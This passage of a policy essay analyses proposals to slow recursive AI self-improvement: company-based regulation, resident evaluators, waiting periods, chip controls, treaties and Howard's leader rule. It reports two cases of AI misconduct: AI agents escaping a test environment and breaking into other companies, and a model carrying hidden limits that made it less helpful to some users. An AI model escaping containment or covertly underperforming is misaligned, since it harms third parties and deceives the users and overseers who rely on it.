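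Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that the company is a better trigger for regulation than the model. Training computation has become a poor guide to risk, because a reasoning model can gain ability by computing for longer when it answers. Many dangers also come from how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its weights and what it lets its models do internally. They suggested a trigger based on spending, such as $1 billion a year on AI research.

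A company-based rule fits the lab boundary well because it would cover the review process, the agents' permissions and the unreleased models together. It also wouldn't need a new definition whenever developers changed how they train. It would miss a small company that found a much cheaper method, but this gap is narrow for now because a frontier lab needs so many chips. SB 53 is a compromise between model-based and company-based rules, since its main duties depend on both a model's training and a company's revenue.

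### Evaluators on the premises

In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices from inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would require frontier companies to give such evaluators "employee-like access". Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to the examiners that supervisors place inside banks.

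METR is only partly like a bank examiner, because bank examiners work for a supervisor that can restrict or close the bank. METR can publish what it finds, subject to redactions, but cannot stop a training run. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five chief executives and OpenAI's president signed in September, does not change this. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the accord recommends internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. These measures are all voluntary, and several of the companies already had some of them in place.

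Amodei's proposed law would add the missing power by letting the government block an internal training run as well as a release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train, and the most far-reaching idea in the essay. The law would also give someone a reason to measure feedback before a run starts, since an evaluator inside the lab can see how much of the last model's work went into the next one.

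### A wait before the next generation

Another of Amodei's proposals would slow the loop directly. After training a significantly more capable model, a frontier company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The proposal has no legal force. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Parekh describes as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment. Anthropic can use the new model immediately for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. That delay happens once, while a waiting period applies to every generation.

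Burtsev's ceiling on amplification is a factor of the reproduction number per delay period. The next table shows how much a wait would lower that ceiling, assuming a reproduction number of 1.2 and adding the whole wait to the existing delay.

| Wait | Highest yearly growth of a gain, 6-month delay | Highest yearly growth of a gain, 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 107% |
| 14 days | 40% | 88% |
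| 60 days | 32% | 55% |
| 9 months | 16% | 20% |

A fixed wait therefore has the most effect when the lab's cycle is short, which is when people would most want to slow it down. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 60-day-old model is behind the newest one by a factor of only about 1.2. If efficiency tripled every month, it would be behind by a factor of almost nine.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a less encouraging result from a different model, the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in his first essay, in September, that pacing might add "an extra year or two". If the effect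 kept growing at the same rate, one extra year would require a wait of about six months.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the plan is absurdly weak. He compares it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop. Six more generations with 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks careful companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two disagree mainly about whether safety work can keep up at any speed near the present one, and the length of the wait doesn't settle that.

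A legal wait also needs a clear start, because otherwise a company could claim that a model was still in training or improve it in steps too small to count. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. The developer may then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. Each new version is compared with the last model that completed its wait, so small steps add up and eventually trigger the rule. An auditor could allow early use of one version in an emergency. annawang prefers to let training continue during the wait, since blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

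The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter variant, in which only AIs trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research. This would have far more effect, but it would also make cheating far more tempting. Any such rule also has to separate safety research from capability research. Anthropic's most successful automated project, for example, looked for a better way for weak models to supervise strong ones, which might count as either.

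### Chips, weights and treaties

Across the whole field, chips are the easiest thing to control, because they are physical and few factories can make them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly. Exporters need a licence for covered chips, but smuggling and rented computing power abroad leave gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Export controls do nothing to slow an American lab, and might even help it get more chips.

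Whether a limit on chips slows the pace or weakens the feedback depends on where the boundary is drawn. For a software loop, chips are an outside input, so a shortage affects only the pace, unless it also makes each gain harder to test. If the loop includes using revenue to buy chips that lead to better models, a limit breaks part of it. In the earlier example, a lab had three loops of strength 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A rule that stopped it from turning revenue into extra chips would leave the software loop and a small contribution from purchased data. The total would fall from 1.1 to 0.66.

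Limits on chips slow AI progress only when chips are scarce. In Burtsev's simulation, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. If the world has eight times the computing capacity AGI needs when AGI arrives, chips never hold back progress. If it has only twice what AGI needs, chips lengthen the interval between AGI and superintelligence, and if it has three quarters, they delay both.

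In September, Amodei considered limits on the computing power used for capability research. By November, Parekh reports, he preferred capability thresholds, under which a qualified agency would block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. Unlike limits on computing power, thresholds reward a company for making a model safer. But the limits are easier to verify, because an inspector can count chips, while deciding whether safeguards match a model's abilities requires tests and judgement.

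Limits on open weights would weaken the links between labs. Neither American nor European law contains a general ban on releasing weights, and few people at the leading companies openly ask for one. Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter in favour of open weights last summer, but said it had never advocated a ban (Willison, 2026). It asked instead for action against large-scale distillation. A national ban would leave a gap, because the strongest open models come from Chinese companies and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

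More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted tools for a future slowdown, and their central request was American support for an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). The letter created no duties. OpenAI endorsed it in a statement saying that the world will at some point need to pace AI progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

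A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to slow down while society adapted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why agreement in principle is not enough. Each lab might prefer that all labs slow down, but each is better off racing whether or not the others slow down. Anthropic chose 14 days even though its own chief executive recommends at least 60, as one would expect from a company in this position.

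A treaty could in principle bind everyone at once. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit very large training runs, move large groups of AI chips to monitored sites, and restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. No government has adopted it. So far the United States and China have agreed on something much smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

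The restriction on research is the most contentious part, but a treaty without it would weaken every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, a fixed cap on training computation allows the equivalent of 27 times as much after three years, or 1,000 times as much if efficiency grows tenfold annually. A research ban would deal with the software loop directly, wherever it runs. But it would require governments to police ideas and small experiments, which are much easier to hide than data centres, and it would stop useful work along with dangerous work.

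### Should the leader give up its best model?

In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed what he called an easy way to slow recursive self-improvement. Under his rule, the lab with the top-ranked model could not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier then couldn't advance "by definition" and that no lab would gain a dangerous amount of power (quoted in Willison, 2026). He doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he argued that a leader who calls for one should accept this rule first.

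He was responding to Anthropic, which had done nearly the reverse. It was using its best model for its own research and had built hidden limits into Claude Fable 5 that made it less helpful to people developing rival frontier models. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It withdrew the policy after researchers protested.

The two parts of Howard's rule have opposite effects. Suppose lab A leads, lab B follows, and each unit of gain at either lab produces another 0.8 units at the same lab. Lab A also gets 0.3 units from each unit gained at lab B. The ban halves lab A's internal figure to 0.4. Lab B gets 0.5 units from each unit gained at lab A if it can use lab A's top model, and 0.1 if it can't.

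| | Joint value before the rule | Joint value after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lab B could already use the top model | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| The rule gives lab B access for the first time | 0.97 | 1.04 |

The rule weakens feedback if the model is already on sale, because it only removes the leader's own use of it. If the leader had kept the model private, the rule opens a new link between the labs, and the field starts to amplify gains that had been fading. These numbers are invented, and under them lab A benefits a good deal from lab B's discoveries. If lab A got only 0.1 back, the second case would stay at 0.9 before and after the rule.

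The frontier could advance even when feedback weakens, with the labs taking turns pushing it forward. Lab B would work with the best model in the world and might soon overtake lab A, since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The ban would then apply to lab B instead, and lab A could again use the best available model, now lab B's.

That would still significantly reduce the danger of one company or one system pulling far ahead. But the rule would reward a lab for ranking second, and a lab could avoid it by keeping its strongest model out of the rankings. The rule also conflicts with withholding dangerous models, because "everyone else" would include people who want to use them for attacks. A safer version might give access only to vetted rivals. Amodei's waiting period avoids that problem by temporarily keeping the newest model away from everyone's capability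 research, though it does less to limit the leader's power.

### What secrecy buys and costs

By contrast, when a leading lab stops sharing its work, it breaks the loop between the labs, as in the earlier two-lab example, but its own loop continues.

Secrecy also increases the leader's lead. Suppose capability triples every year and secrecy lengthens the followers' lag from three months to six. The leader would go from 1.3 times as capable as the followers to 1.7 times. Forbidding the leader to learn from its rivals would also break the loop between the labs, and it would narrow the lead, but nobody could stop the leader from reading their work.

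Keeping weights secret is easier to justify than keeping everything secret. Protecting weights from theft prevents a thief from suddenly gaining the leader's whole position, and Anthropic gives it as one reason for delaying its next model. Secrecy about the pace of research makes the other rules harder to apply, because outsiders can't tell when a lab has crossed a threshold. Evaluators inside the lab can partly solve this problem. They can see methods the company would not publish and tell a regulator how fast research is moving, without telling a rival how to match it.

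### Capture, evasion and foreign rivals

The most common complaint about these proposals is regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape rules to suit themselves. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has faced this accusation for supporting regulation. There is a reasonable case for this complaint. Audits and resident evaluators cost a smaller share of revenue at a company with billions in sales, and an agency that judges "matching safeguards" will depend on the leading labs for expertise. A rule that blocks stronger models could also preserve the current ranking of labs.

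Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups. He also wants federal law to leave states free to go further, and opposes letting compliance protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The worry about expertise remains, and addressing it would take a well-paid agency with its own researchers and computing power. The clearest test of motives is whether a leading company supports rules that burden it more than its rivals, and Howard's challenge remains unanswered by that test.

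Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman made a weaker proposal. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with the limits rising only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh notes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September.

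Companies might also restructure to escape a rule. One firm could train models while a nominally separate firm used them for research, or a lab could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold. SB 53 addresses the simplest version of this by counting affiliates' revenue. A stricter law could also count contractors and any partner with early access to unreleased weights. Model-based rules are easier to evade, because a company can split one system into several models or put most of the improvement into the scaffold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is harder to evade, because combined spending is hard to hide from an auditor.

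Foreign rivals are a harder problem. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. The 126-day delay in Gould and Bostock's model would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. Measured by open weights, the lead is only about three months.

Subtracting one number from the other overstates the loss, because followers learn from the leader and would slow down somewhat if the leader did. Amodei would also pair the wait with tighter chip controls to slow China, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. These arguments are persuasive for a wait of weeks. A nine-month rule would probably lose the United States more than its whole lead, so it would need either much stronger chip controls or a Chinese government willing to adopt the same rule.
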